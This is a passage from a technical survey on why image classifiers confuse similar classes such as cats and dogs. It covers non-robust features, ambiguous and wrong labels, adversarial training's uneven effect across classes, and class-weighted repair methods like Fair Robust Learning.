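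Spurious features can therefore make a network more robust, at least while they remain reliable. If the classes were in their usual order, cats and dogs had different tints, as did automobiles and trucks, but birds and deer had the same tint. The tints should then have reduced confusion between cats and dogs much more than between birds and deer. Moayeri and colleagues report only overall accuracy, but confusion matrices for the same networks would be a simple way to test how a spurious feature affects particular pairs of classes.

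### Separating robust and non-robust features

A network can also rely on patterns that people can't see. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function f that turns a picture x into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. For two classes with labels y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it is correlated with the label:

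average of y · f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst allowed perturbation:

average of [ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

Suppose two features each have a correlation of 0.4 with the label, and an attack can lower the first correlation by 0.3 and the second by 0.7. The first feature is robust because its correlation stays positive, at 0.1. The second feature's correlation falls to −0.3, so it now points to the wrong class. This second feature is useful but non-robust, like the weak features in the model by Xu and colleagues.

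Nobody can simply delete the non-robust features from a photograph, so Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to build new pictures. For each training picture, say a cat, they did the following:

1. Record the values in the network's second-to-last layer, which contains the features it uses to choose a class.
2. Pick another training picture at random, regardless of its class.
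3. Adjust this second picture by gradient descent until it produces nearly the same values as the cat.
4. Add the adjusted picture to the new dataset with the label "cat".

The features that the robust network uses now match the label, while other features come mostly from the random picture and shouldn't predict the label. When Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on these pictures in the standard way, it had good clean accuracy and considerable robustness on the original test set. As a control, they repeated the procedure with a standard network as the source, and training on that dataset also gave good clean accuracy but almost no robustness. Both results held when the new network had a different design from the source, so they didn't just reflect the weights of one particular network.

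In another experiment, the researchers perturbed each picture slightly until a standard network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then labelled it with that class. To a person, the dataset looks almost entirely mislabelled. A network trained on it still correctly classified 63.3% of the original CIFAR-10 test pictures. In a stricter version, they always changed each class to the same wrong class, so a network that learned from the visible content would misclassify the test pictures. Accuracy was still 43.7%, far above the 10% expected from guessing.

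Ilyas and colleagues obtained a more robust network by changing only the training data, so adversarial vulnerability depends on the data. This weakens DeepInspect's argument that class confusions, because they come from the training data, are unrelated to adversarial perturbations. Both problems could depend on the data and still have different causes, but an origin in the data isn't a reason to think they are independent.

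Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated these experiments. They confirmed the main results but found that the robustness is limited:

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack, ε = 3/255 | Accuracy under attack, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original pictures | 94.1% | 3.7% | 0.7% |
| Adversarial, original pictures | 87.8% | 83.2% | 61.6% |
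| Standard, robust-feature pictures | 84.5% | 42.2% | 2.0% |
| Standard, non-robust-feature pictures | 81.5% | 3.4% | 2.0% |

Training on the robust-feature pictures helped against small perturbations but was almost useless at 8/255. Crawford and colleagues attribute this to non-robust features that remain in the pictures, which standard training then picks up. When they used the resulting network as the source for another dataset, the new pictures looked more like the non-robust set than the robust one.

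They also found that some successful attacks have little to do with features in the data. They trained four more copies of each network from different random starting points and checked whether an attack on the original also changed the copies' predictions. An attack should do so if it changes a feature that every network learns from the data, but not if it exploits a quirk of one network.

For the adversarially trained network at 8/255, 36.6% of the successful attacks barely affected the copies, changing their predictions by less than a tenth of the typical difference between two pictures from the classes involved. For the standard network, the share was 64.3% at 1/255 but 0.2% at 8/255. The cutoff of a tenth is arbitrary, and Crawford and colleagues think the two kinds of attack lie on a continuum. Still, a substantial share of the errors an attack causes in a robust network doesn't seem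 to be explained by the training data alone.

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, 2021) give another reason why the two kinds of feature are hard to separate. They suggest that many non-robust features respond to small parts of larger, visible patterns, such as a cat's whiskers. To test this, they trained a network on a randomly relabelled dataset, where mainly non-robust features predict the label. They then tested it on pictures rebuilt from robust networks, where only robust features should be useful. If the two kinds were unrelated, accuracy on CIFAR-10 should have been about 10%, but it was 21% to 23%.

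Some robust features may have leaked into the training set, so Springer and colleagues repeated the test with the fixed wrong classes, where any leaked robust features would lower the accuracy. Accuracy fell to between 11% and 14%, which suggests that the overlap on CIFAR-10 is real but small. The evidence was stronger on a nine-class version of ImageNet, where accuracy in the same control was 22% to 24%, compared with 11% for guessing.

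Benz and colleagues found that networks trained on mainly robust or mainly non-robust features have similar weak classes. But if the robust-feature pictures also contain non-robust features, the two networks may have learned more of the same features than the dataset names suggest.

The way the datasets are built could also transfer weak classes from the source network to the new one. If the source network represents a cat almost like a dog, the procedure creates a picture with those dog-like values and labels it "cat". A new network trained on such pictures may do poorly on cats because the source network did. Benz and colleagues' result is therefore compatible with the weak classes coming from CIFAR-10, but it doesn't rule out that the source networks contributed.

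### Tracing and changing individual pictures

Data attribution estimates how much each training picture affects a prediction. It could show whether a network labels a cat as a dog because of the dataset as a whole or because of a few influential pictures. *Datamodels* (2022) reports an experiment on 300 random CIFAR-10 test pictures. For each one, the researchers averaged the scores of about 10,000 networks to find the most likely wrong class. They then gave that wrong label to the training pictures that most supported the correct prediction, changing between 2 and 256 labels. They retrained 20 networks on each altered dataset and estimated how many labels had to change to overturn the prediction.

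Relabelling required far fewer pictures than removal did. This makes sense because relabelling a cat as a dog adds evidence for "dog" as well as taking away evidence for "cat". The experiment changes only the data and averages over many training runs, so it is strong evidence that particular training pictures can cause particular errors.

The researchers created new errors by planting wrong labels, so the experiment doesn't show that such pictures cause the usual confusions. Explaining those would mean starting with cat pictures that networks already misclassify as dogs and finding out which training pictures are responsible. Doing this separately for standard and adversarially trained networks would also show whether the same training pictures are responsible in both.

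### Does adding pictures help?

If networks confuse cats with dogs because they have seen too few of them, more pictures of the same kind should help, but only up to a point. In the earlier example with two overlapping bell curves, even the best possible threshold mislabels 8.5% of the points, and more training data would not lower that figure. Lowering it would take a new feature that separates the classes better, which a sharper picture might provide.

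Adding more pictures of the same kind won't make the background less misleading either. If the Waterbirds training set were ten times as large but still had 95% of the birds on their usual background, the background would predict the label just as well as before. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021) questions the advice to "just collect more data" for this kind of problem and reports that, on four datasets including Waterbirds, discarding pictures until all combinations of class and attribute were equally common worked about as well as more elaborate methods. *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)* (2024) instead uses data attribution to select training pictures, so nobody has to label the backgrounds first.

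Waterbirds has only two classes, so a network that misclassifies a waterbird always labels it a landbird. Improving accuracy on birds with unusual backgrounds therefore reduces the confusion between the two classes. The two methods show that the choice of training pictures can matter more than their number, at least where the misleading feature is known to be strong. Nobody has shown that a feature of this kind causes the confusions between CIFAR-10 classes.

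Generating pictures is an easy way to get more training data, and it improves overall robustness. *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* (2024) reports that larger synthetic training sets generally made networks more robust, and that detailed captions produced better training pictures than class names alone. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) combines pictures from a diffusion model, a type of image generator, with a technique that aligns the classifier's internal features with the generator's. The combination consistently improved robustness on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

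We can't tell from such averages whether particular confusions shrink. Generated pictures might even make a confusion worse if the generator produces, for example, cats that look somewhat like dogs.

*FERD* (2025) is more relevant to the question. It studies how a small network can learn robustness from a larger one, using generated pictures because the original training data is unavailable. Generating equally many pictures of every class still left large differences in robustness between classes, so equal numbers are not enough to remove these differences, just as on CIFAR-10. Attacks could also reach some wrong classes much more easily than others.

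The method in *FERD* generates more pictures of the weaker classes and changes the training attacks so that they aim at all wrong classes equally often. An improvement from the full method can't be credited to the extra pictures alone, because the change to the attacks affects the training objective.

The most direct test would be to add new cat and dog pictures to CIFAR-10, retrain a standard and a robust network several times, and compare their confusion matrices with those of networks retrained with the same number of new ship and horse pictures instead. The closest experiment so far is DeepInspect's retraining on COCO with extra pictures of bats and gloves.

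## Ambiguous and wrong labels as a cause

Adding pictures of cats and dogs helps only if their labels are right, and for some pictures no single label is clearly right. Labels can fail in three ways:

- The label is wrong. A photograph plainly shows a cat, but the dataset lists it as a dog.
- Several labels fit. A cat and a dog sit side by side, and the dataset records only one of them.
- The picture doesn't hold enough information. At 32 by 32 pixels, a dark shape on a sofa could be either animal.

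A confusion matrix allows one correct label per picture, so each of these cases produces errors that better training can't fully remove. If a network recognises the mislabelled cat, its answer is recorded as mistaking a dog for a cat. If it names the dog in a picture of both animals, it is marked wrong when the dataset lists the cat. Even the best possible network has to guess at the dark shape. These errors will tend to involve the same pairs of classes, because people also mix up classes that look alike.

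If 70% of people would call a certain picture a cat and 30% would call it a dog, a dataset with 100 such pictures, each labelled by one randomly chosen person, will have about 30 labelled "dog". The best single prediction is "cat", which gets those 30 wrong. Predicting "cat" at random 70% of the time and "dog" otherwise is worse, with 42 expected errors (100 × 2 × 0.7 × 0.3). Another 100 pictures that lean towards dog by the same margin would add about 30 errors in the other direction, producing the kind of symmetric confusion that Benz and colleagues found in CIFAR-10.

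Collecting more votes makes the labels more consistent. A majority of five people would still choose "dog" for the first kind of picture about 16% of the time, but a majority of 500 almost never would. A network could then score perfectly by learning the majority's answer, even though some of the animals might be dogs.

Ambiguity should also make a picture easier to attack. If 70% of people label a picture "cat" and 30% label it "dog", cross-entropy is lowest on average when the network gives those classes probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. The cat score then leads the dog score by ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. If the split is 99% to 1%, the lead is 4.6. Score differences don't translate directly into pixel changes, but an attack on the ambiguous cat has a much smaller lead to overcome, and "dog" is the obvious class for it to reach.

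### How often people disagree about CIFAR-10

For *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019), Peterson, Battleday and colleagues collected new labels for all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures and published them as CIFAR-10H. They recruited 2,571 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each person classified 200 pictures, 20 per class, by clicking one of ten labels, with no time limit. Every 20 trials, an obvious picture appeared as an attention check, and the researchers excluded the 14 people who scored below 75% on these checks. That left 511,400 judgements, or about 51 per picture.

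Most of the disagreement is in about 30% of the pictures. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) uses the same data to give each picture an uncertainty score, and more than 80% of the scores are below 0.1. It also reports that the pictures networks misclassify tend to be more uncertain, and that this tendency is stronger in more accurate networks. This fits the idea that better training removes avoidable errors and leaves those on ambiguous pictures. However, an odd pose or a bad crop could make a picture hard for both people and networks without making the correct label impossible to determine.

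Neither work measures how much of the confusion between cats and dogs, or any other commonly confused pair, comes from ambiguous pictures. One could estimate this from CIFAR-10H by taking every cat that a network labels as a dog and checking how many people also labeled it a dog. Comparing a standard network with an adversarially trained one would show whether the added errors fall mainly on ambiguous cats or on obvious ones.

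Outright mistakes in the labels are rarer. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, searched ten test sets for them. They classified each picture with a network that had not been trained on it, then flagged the picture if another class looked much more probable than the given label. For each flagged picture, five Mechanical Turk workers chose between the given label, the suggested one, both and neither. The given label counted as an error if fewer than three workers chose it.

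| Test set | Pictures | Label errors | Suggested label fits | Both fit | Neither fits | No majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 54 | 18 | 0 | 4 | 32 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10,000 | 585 | 318 | 20 | 37 | 210 |
| ImageNet | 50,000 | 2,916 | 1,428 | 597 | 293 | 598 |

In CIFAR-10, the most common outcome was disagreement among the workers, and none of the pictures had two valid labels. In this test, whether a picture counts as mislabelled or ambiguous depends partly on chance. If people split 70 to 30 in favour of the given label, most of the five workers would still reject it about 16% of the time.

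These counts put a rough limit on how many errors faulty labels can explain. The CIFAR-10 networks of Benz and colleagues misclassified about 710 test pictures after standard training and 2,110 after adversarial training. If all 54 faulty labels caused errors, they would explain about 8% of the first number and 3% of the second. The true count of faulty labels may be higher, since the workers saw only the 275 flagged pictures, but even if all 275 were faulty, they would explain about 13% of the adversarially trained network's errors. The share could be larger for cats and dogs than for other pairs. Both networks were tested on the same labels, so faulty ones can hardly explain the 1,400 errors that adversarial training added.

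### Corrected labels for ImageNet

ImageNet has far more label problems, partly because of how its creators collected the labels. They showed annotators a picture with one proposed label and asked whether it was valid. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) relabelled 10,000 of the validation pictures by having annotators choose a label for each object from a short list of candidates. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) introduced new validation labels, called ReaL, and estimated that they remove more than half of the labelling mistakes.

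Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled all 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures. Seven trained annotators worked through groups of related classes and drew a box around every object that stood out at first glance. They could consult suggestions from several models. According to the new labels, about 12% of the original ones are wrong, which includes the 3.8% of pictures that show no ImageNet class. A third of the pictures have more than one valid label. Earlier efforts put that share between 11% and 22%, so the estimate depends heavily on how thoroughly annotators look.

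One of their corrections shows that an image alone may not be enough to determine the right label. ImageNet labeled a snake as a Saharan horned viper, which looks nearly identical to a sidewinder to a non-expert. The researchers settled on sidewinder only after an image search led them to the photographer, a wildlife biologist in Utah.

Correcting the labels raised the accuracy of four networks trained on ImageNet by only 0.05 to 1.2 points, even though many labels had been wrong and the new scoring accepts any valid label. General-purpose language models that can process pictures gained 5 to 6 points. The ImageNet networks probably gained less because they had learned the labellers' mistakes, and so lost about as many points from the corrections as they gained.

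Northcutt and colleagues found the same thing when they compared networks of different sizes. On the mislabelled pictures, larger networks' predictions matched the original labels more often than smaller networks' did, but matched the corrected labels less often. Label errors can therefore hide a confusion as well as create one. If the training and test sets both label some tigers as cheetahs, a network that makes the same mistake is scored as correct.

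Amerehi and Healy scored their ImageNet networks against both the original labels and the ReaL labels, which helps show whether faulty labels explain the effect of adversarial training on classes.

| ResNet-50 | Average error, original labels | Average error, ReaL | Standard deviation between classes, original labels | Standard deviation between classes, ReaL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 20.9% | 19.4% | 15.7 points | 12.8 points |
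| Adversarial training | 32.2% | 29.0% | 17.8 points | 15.2 points |

Better labels reduce the differences between classes in both networks, so faulty or incomplete labels account for some of the spread, but they don't explain why adversarial training increases it. With ReaL labels, adversarial training still adds 9.6 points to the average error, compared with 11.3 under the original labels, and slightly more to the spread (2.5 points instead of 2.1). These results are for classes rather than pairs, but they make it unlikely that label problems alone explain the wider gaps.

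### Wrong training labels and small perturbations

Wrong labels in the training set can also make a network easier to attack. If the network learns to call one particular cat a dog, an attacker may need only a small change to make it call a similar cat a dog too. Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) prove in *How benign is benign overfitting?* that under certain conditions even a few wrong labels leave most pictures open to attack.

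The argument assumes that the pictures form tight clusters, each with a single true class, and that any two points in a cluster are at most 2ρ apart. If a cluster contains one mislabelled training picture, a network that fits the training data perfectly must give that picture the wrong class. An attacker who can make changes of size 2ρ can turn any other picture in the cluster into the mislabelled one, so all of them are vulnerable, even though the network may have almost no error on unaltered pictures.

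For example, take 1,000 equally common clusters and 50,000 training pictures, or 50 per cluster. Suppose 0.54% of the training labels are wrong, the same rate that Northcutt and colleagues found in the CIFAR-10 test set, and that the mistakes are random. The chance that a cluster has no wrong label is

(1 − 0.0054)^50 ≈ 0.76

so about 24% of the clusters are vulnerable because of one wrong label in every 185. More data of the same quality makes this worse. With n equally common clusters and a share η of wrong labels, every cluster contains a wrong label with probability at least 1 − δ once the training set reaches

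(n/η) · ln(n/δ)

pictures. In the example, with δ = 0.05, that is about 1.8 million.

Real photographs are much less tightly clustered. Two pictures of cats usually differ by far more than 8 steps in many colour values, so an attack within the usual limit can't turn one into the other. Sanyal and colleagues acknowledge that networks are much more vulnerable in practice than memorised wrong labels alone would make them, and that removing those labels would not make the networks robust.

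Their experiments support the mechanism. When they gave random labels to a growing share of the MNIST training digits, error under attack rose sharply while clean error rose much more slowly. In a simpler task with noisy copies of one 0 and one 1, successful attacks moved the network's internal representations of pictures close to those of mislabelled training examples from the same true class.

Later theoretical work supports this. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) finds that fitting noise can make a model severely vulnerable to adversarial attack even if the true rule behind the labels is robust. *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (2022) strengthens the guarantee for large training sets, but reports experiments in which natural labelling mistakes did less harm than uniformly random ones. Perhaps this is because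 people mostly mislabel images near a class boundary, where a network would be vulnerable anyway.

This is evidence against the claim that class confusions are unrelated to small perturbations. If annotators mislabel cats mainly as dogs, a network that memorises those labels should be easier to push from cat to dog than from cat to other classes. Sanyal and colleagues used random labels, so they didn't test whether this happens for specific pairs of classes. A test could swap the labels of a few cats and dogs in one training set, and of equally many cats and trucks in another, then compare how often attacks change cat predictions to dog or truck.

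Adversarial training partly avoids the problem by not fitting some wrong labels. Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to 15% of the 60,000 training pictures in MNIST. A standard network fitted all of these labels, while an adversarially trained one misclassified 997 training pictures, 994 of which had random labels. About 8,100 of the 9,000 random labels were wrong, and the adversarially trained network still learned nearly nine in ten of those. It therefore seems to have ignored only a small part of the label noise, although Sanyal and colleagues conclude that robust training ignores such noise.

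Adversarial training also tends not to fit unusual pictures that are correctly labelled, such as a rare kind of cat, because they are hard to distinguish from mislabelled ones. When Sanyal and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with ℓ2 perturbations of up to 1.0, its accuracy on its own training pictures fell from 99.98% to 86.0%, a drop far too large for wrong labels to explain. They also found unusual training pictures that the robust network misclassified, along with closely similar test pictures that it also got wrong. A standard network classified both correctly. Adversarial training can therefore add confusions even if every label is right.

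### Attacks that change what people see

A correct label can also become wrong when an attacker changes the image. Even if people would no longer see a cat in it, any prediction other than "cat" still counts as an error.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, checked how often this happens at the usual limit of 8/255. Their best CIFAR-10 network classified 73.7% of the test pictures correctly under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Three members of the research team then classified the 2,629 attacked pictures that the network had misclassified, rated their confidence in each answer as low or high, and afterwards did the same for the original versions. GPT-4, a language model that can process pictures, also classified the attacked ones.

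The published human score of 90.5% was calculated as if people had correctly classified all 7,371 attacked pictures they didn't see. That implies an average of about 64% on the 2,629 pictures they did see. GPT-4 got 44% right.

Bartoldson and colleagues counted a picture as valid if at least two of the four participants, including GPT-4, gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 pictures, or 7.3% of the test set, were invalid. Their often-repeated figure of about 10% is the human error rate, not the share of invalid pictures. Excluding the invalid pictures raises the network's accuracy under attack from 73.7% to 79.5%.

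In 39% of the invalid pictures, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer. The published examples include a bird that the network mistook for a deer and a deer that it mistook for a bird. Bird and deer are one of DeepInspect's three pairs. The researchers chose these examples to illustrate the effect, so we can't infer from them how common the bird-deer confusion is.

The study was small, and its participants were researchers who knew the dataset and knew about the attack. Their accuracy was about 25% lower on the attacked pictures than on the originals, which means they also misclassified more than a tenth of the originals. Some of the 727 pictures may therefore have been ambiguous before the attack. But seeing the attacked version first could have helped people recognise the original, which would exaggerate the difference.

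Some attacked cat pictures therefore probably no longer count as cats, but Bartoldson and colleagues give no results by class. If the invalid pictures were spread evenly, each class of 1,000 would contain about 73. The robust network tested by Tian, Kuang and colleagues misclassified 738 cats under attack, so invalid pictures would explain only a small part of its errors even if they were several times as common among cats. They matter more for the strongest networks, because those networks make fewer other errors and an attacker may have to make more meaningful changes to fool them.

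Attacks can also make labels ambiguous during training. Bartoldson and colleagues show a horse image that looks like something between a horse and a dog after the weaker attack they used for training, but is still labelled "horse". They call this result preliminary. If such images are common, adversarial training creates its own ambiguous examples, probably most often between similar classes and more often at larger ε. This could be one reason adversarial training does especially badly on classes that closely resemble others.

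### Training with better labels

If forcing one answer on an ambiguous picture does harm, labels that record people's disagreement should help. Peterson and colleagues tested this with standard training. They trained eight network designs on the ordinary CIFAR-10 labels, then trained them further on pictures from the test set, using either ordinary labels or soft labels based on the human answers. They always held some of the test pictures back.

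A control experiment separated the effect of ambiguous pictures from that of similar classes by giving every picture in a class the same soft label. Each cat picture, for example, had the average of the human answers for all cats. For the VGG design, the cross-entropy between the network's predictions and the human answers on held-back pictures fell from 0.54 with ordinary labels to 0.42 with class averages and 0.34 with a separate distribution for each picture. Information about which classes look alike therefore helped, and information about which individual pictures are ambiguous helped further.

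Human labels had a modest effect on robustness. Under an FGSM attack with ε = 4/255, average accuracy across the eight network designs was 24.5% with human labels and 20.8% with ordinary ones. Three designs didn't improve. PGD reduced accuracy to 1% with human labels and 0% without them. Human labels cut the loss under attack by about half, but this may largely mean that the networks were less confident in their wrong answers. Peterson and colleagues did not use adversarial training or report results by class, so their results don't show whether human labels would reduce the confusion between cats and dogs in a robust network. Wei and colleagues' distillation experiments give some reason to expect a benefit, though their soft labels came from another network.

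More detailed labels may also help. Sanyal and colleagues trained one network on all 100 classes of CIFAR-100 and another on the dataset's 20 broader groups of classes, both without adversarial training. When they added up the first network's scores within each group, it was more robust than the second at telling the groups apart, at every perturbation size they tried. By analogy, labelling breeds of cat and dog might give a network better features for separating the two animals, even if it then confused the breeds.

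For adversarial training, Amerehi and Healy added entries to each ImageNet label to record how they had altered the picture. The original class kept 97% of the label's weight, and the new entries got the other 3%.

| Adversarial training | Clean error | Standard deviation between classes, clean | Error under PGD | Standard deviation between classes, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary labels | 32.2% | 17.8 points | 70.3% | 15.8 points |
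| Extended labels | 26.7% | 16.8 points | 32.7% | 15.3 points |

The extended labels lowered the error rates on clean pictures and under attack, but the spread in error between classes narrowed much less. Relative to the average error, the spread grew from 0.55 to 0.63 on clean pictures and from 0.22 to 0.47 under attack, so the classes became less equal by that measure.

The robust error is surprisingly close to the clean error, and Amerehi and Healy measured it only with PGD. Testing with a stronger attack would show how much of the gain is real. The extra entries also contain no information about what the picture shows, so a picture of a cat that a third of people would call a dog still has a label with no weight on "dog".

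## Choosing a defence for confused classes

Correcting labels, raising the perturbation limit and giving cats more weight in training all change a network's mistakes, but they address different failures. A developer who wants a network to stop confusing cats with dogs first has to find out whether it does so on ordinary pictures or only when someone attacks a picture within a norm limit. The apparent errors may also be correct predictions scored against wrong labels.

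### Measuring the failure

A clean confusion matrix shows the errors a classifier makes on ordinary pictures. *Repairing Group-Level Errors for DNNs Using Weighted Regularization* (Zhong, Tian and colleagues, 2022), four of whose authors helped design DeepInspect, gives an example from a CIFAR-10 network. The network mistook cats for dogs and dogs for cats at an average rate of 8.1%, compared with 2.5% for the next most confused pair. With 1,000 test pictures per class, that is 162 mistakes between cats and dogs and 50 for the next pair.

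To measure errors under attack, the developer needs a second confusion matrix, made with a strong attack at an ε that a real attacker could plausibly use. An untargeted attack may produce any wrong label, so targeted attacks from cat to dog and from dog to cat would measure confusion between the two classes more directly.

Relabelling a sample of images shows whether the labels are at fault. The developer collects images of cats and dogs that the network seems to have mixed up, adds some that it got right, and asks several people to label them without seeing the dataset's labels or the network's predictions. If none of 100 apparent mistakes turns out to be a label error, the true share of label errors among such mistakes is probably below 3%.

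Worst-class accuracy is a useful warning sign, but it doesn't identify which pair of classes the network confuses. Zhong and colleagues point out that a network can be about equally accurate on every class and still confuse some pairs heavily.

Average robust accuracy is even less informative, because it can hide a weak class. *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested a CIFAR-10 network that other researchers had trained with a million extra generated images. Its accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 61.0% but was only 33.8% on its worst class.

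### Have the errors gone or only moved?

A method can improve accuracy on cats just by labelling more animals as cats. To detect this, we can add the number of cats labelled dog to the number of dogs labelled cat, and compare the totals before and after applying the method. The invented results below are for 1,000 cats and 1,000 dogs.

| Network | Cats labelled dog | Dogs labelled cat | Sum for the pair | Cats and dogs given another label | All errors on cats and dogs |
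|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 250 | 150 | 400 | 200 | 600 |
| A | 150 | 250 | 400 | 200 | 600 |
| B | 150 | 150 | 300 | 300 | 600 |
| C | 180 | 120 | 300 | 200 | 500 |

Network A only moved errors from cats to dogs. Network B has a smaller sum for the pair, but it now mistakes 100 more cats and dogs for frogs, deer and other classes. Only network C separates the two classes better. Overall accuracy also matters, because a network could do well on this table while labelling many frogs as cats.

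Small changes in the sum could easily be chance. For example, if a network's errors between cats and dogs fell from 162 to 140 after retraining, several training runs or more test pictures would be needed to tell whether the retraining helped.

Trading one kind of error for the other can still be worthwhile if one does more harm. Benz and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, where missing a pedestrian is worse than most other mistakes. But if training has already put the boundary where the sum of the two kinds of error is smallest, as in the earlier example with two bell curves, moving it can only increase that sum.

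### Weights for whole classes

Benz and colleagues borrowed a remedy from research on datasets with rare classes. It multiplies the loss on each class by a weight that starts at 1. After every epoch, the weight goes up by 0.05 if the class's accuracy is average or lower, and down by 0.05 otherwise.

The rule ignores how far a class is from the average, so a class 30 points behind gains no more weight than one that is one point behind. As published, it also has no lower limit on the weights. A class that stayed above average for 20 epochs would reach a weight of zero, and further reductions would make training reward mistakes on that class.

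The results for a 56-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 were:

| Training and test pictures | Average accuracy | Worst class compared with the average |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, clean | 92.9% → 91.1% | about −9 → under −3 points |
| Adversarial, clean | 78.9% → 75% | about −30 → −10 points |
| Adversarial, under attack | 48.8% → 40.2% | over −30 → about −15 points |

Under attack, accuracy on cats, the worst class, moved about 15 points closer to the average, but it rose by only about 7 points. The rest of the change came from the average falling by 8.6 points. In a test set of 10,000 pictures, the network correctly classified about 70 more cats and about 930 fewer pictures from the other nine classes. These figures don't show how many of the new errors were dogs labelled as cats, but the method didn't make the classes easier to separate overall.

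Benz and colleagues also tried fixed weights for cats in standard training. A weight of 10 raised accuracy on cats from 83.7% to 84.1%, or four more correct pictures, but lowered overall accuracy from 92.9% to 90.8%, or 210 fewer. A weight of 100 raised accuracy on cats to 97.0% but lowered overall accuracy to 60.9%. Most of the new errors were probably pictures of other classes labelled as cats, because a missed cat counted 100 times as much in the loss as any other mistake.

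In TRADES, β controls how strongly training penalises changes in the prediction when a picture is slightly altered. Tian, Kuang and colleagues gave each class its own β and lowered only the one for dogs, from 6 to 0.5. Training then kept a narrower margin around dogs, which let the boundary between cats and dogs move away from cats.

Under the Temperature-PGD attack, accuracy rose from 26.2% to 33.6% on cats and fell from 43.0% to 34.1% on dogs. The network got 74 more cats right and 89 more dogs wrong, a net increase of 15 errors, which is small enough to be chance. The method therefore seems to have shifted errors from cats to dogs without reducing the total.

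When the same team added this training method to the white backgrounds they had put behind the test cats, the number of cats labelled as dogs fell from 136 to 84 under attack and from 59 to 24 without an attack. A weight that applies only to the robustness term therefore seems to affect ordinary confusions too, which is further evidence that confusions with and without an attack are not independent.

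Under attack, though, the adjusted network labelled 52 fewer cats as dogs but only 32 more correctly. The other 20 got other wrong labels, as in network B. Tian, Kuang and colleagues don't report how many dogs the adjusted network labelled as cats, so we can't calculate the sum for the pair.

### Fair Robust Learning

Xu and colleagues turned fairness between classes into a constraint on training. Their method, Fair Robust Learning, minimises the overall robust error on the condition that no class's clean error or boundary error exceeds the average by more than a set tolerance. It starts from a network that has already had robust training and repeats these steps:

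1. Measure the clean and boundary errors of each class on 300 pictures held back from training.
2. If the clean error of a class is too high, increase the weight on its clean loss in proportion to the excess.
3. If its boundary error is too high, increase the weight on its boundary loss, the perturbation limit for that class, or both.
4. Train the network with the new settings.

The tolerance was 5 or 7 points, which is not much more than the measurement error. With 300 pictures and an error rate of 30%, sampling alone can shift the result by about 5 points in either direction.

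Separate weights for the clean and boundary errors matter because a method can also reduce one while increasing the other within the same class. When Xu and colleagues raised only the weight on the boundary error for deer, that error fell but the clean error for deer rose. Raising the perturbation limit for deer reduced the boundary error without increasing the clean error.

The table gives error rates on CIFAR-10 under a PGD attack, with a tolerance of 5 points.

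| Training | Average clean | Worst-class clean | Average robust | Worst-class robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 15.5% | 33.8% | 56.4% | 82.7% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 19.6% | 39.1% | 49.3% | 77.6% |
| Fair Robust Learning, weights | 16.0% | 22.5% | 57.6% | 73.3% |
| Fair Robust Learning, limits | 16.9% | 24.9% | 51.9% | 75.5% |
| Fair Robust Learning, both | 17.0% | 26.8% | 52.7% | 69.5% |

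(The clean error of 33.8% is presumably for cats, though it differs slightly from the paper's other figures for them.)

Changing only the weights mostly moved clean errors from one class to others. Errors on the class that had been worst fell by at least 113, but the total for all ten classes rose by 50, so errors on the other nine rose by at least 163. The combined version did better under attack, reducing robust error by 13.2 points on the worst class and 3.7 points on average, so it can't have simply moved errors to other classes.

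Part of that gain probably comes from the larger perturbation limits, which rose to as much as 16/255 and made training stricter overall. TRADES had an even lower average robust error without correcting for classes. The combined version's average clean error was also 1.5 points higher than that of PGD training.

Later tests disagree on whether Fair Robust Learning improves worst-class accuracy over TRADES. Jin and colleagues and *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* both applied the combined version to a WideResNet-34-10 network and measured accuracy under AutoAttack. Jin and colleagues report worst-class accuracy of 35.4%, compared with 23.2% for TRADES. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* reports 27.4%, compared with 27.7%. In both tests, average accuracy was between two and three points lower than with TRADES. Jin and colleagues report the best result from 80 epochs of further training,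 which may explain some of the difference.

The effect of Fair Robust Learning also depends on the starting network. Jin and colleagues applied it to a network trained with a stronger version of TRADES that perturbs the network's weights during training. Worst-class accuracy rose only from 25.8% to 27.7%, and average accuracy fell from 56.2% to 46.5%.

### Repairs aimed at one pair

The methods so far respond to weak classes, whereas Zhong and colleagues start from a pair that the developer names. They propose five repairs:

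- **Weighted augmentation** gives the two classes more weight in the retraining data.
- **Weighted batch normalisation** shifts the values inside the layers that rescale a network's signals.
- **Weighted loss** puts more weight on the pictures involved in the confusion.
- **Distance-based regularisation** adds a term to the loss that acts on the centres of the two classes in the network's internal representation.
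- **Weighted output smoothing** multiplies the network's outputs for the two classes by a constant below 1, with no retraining.

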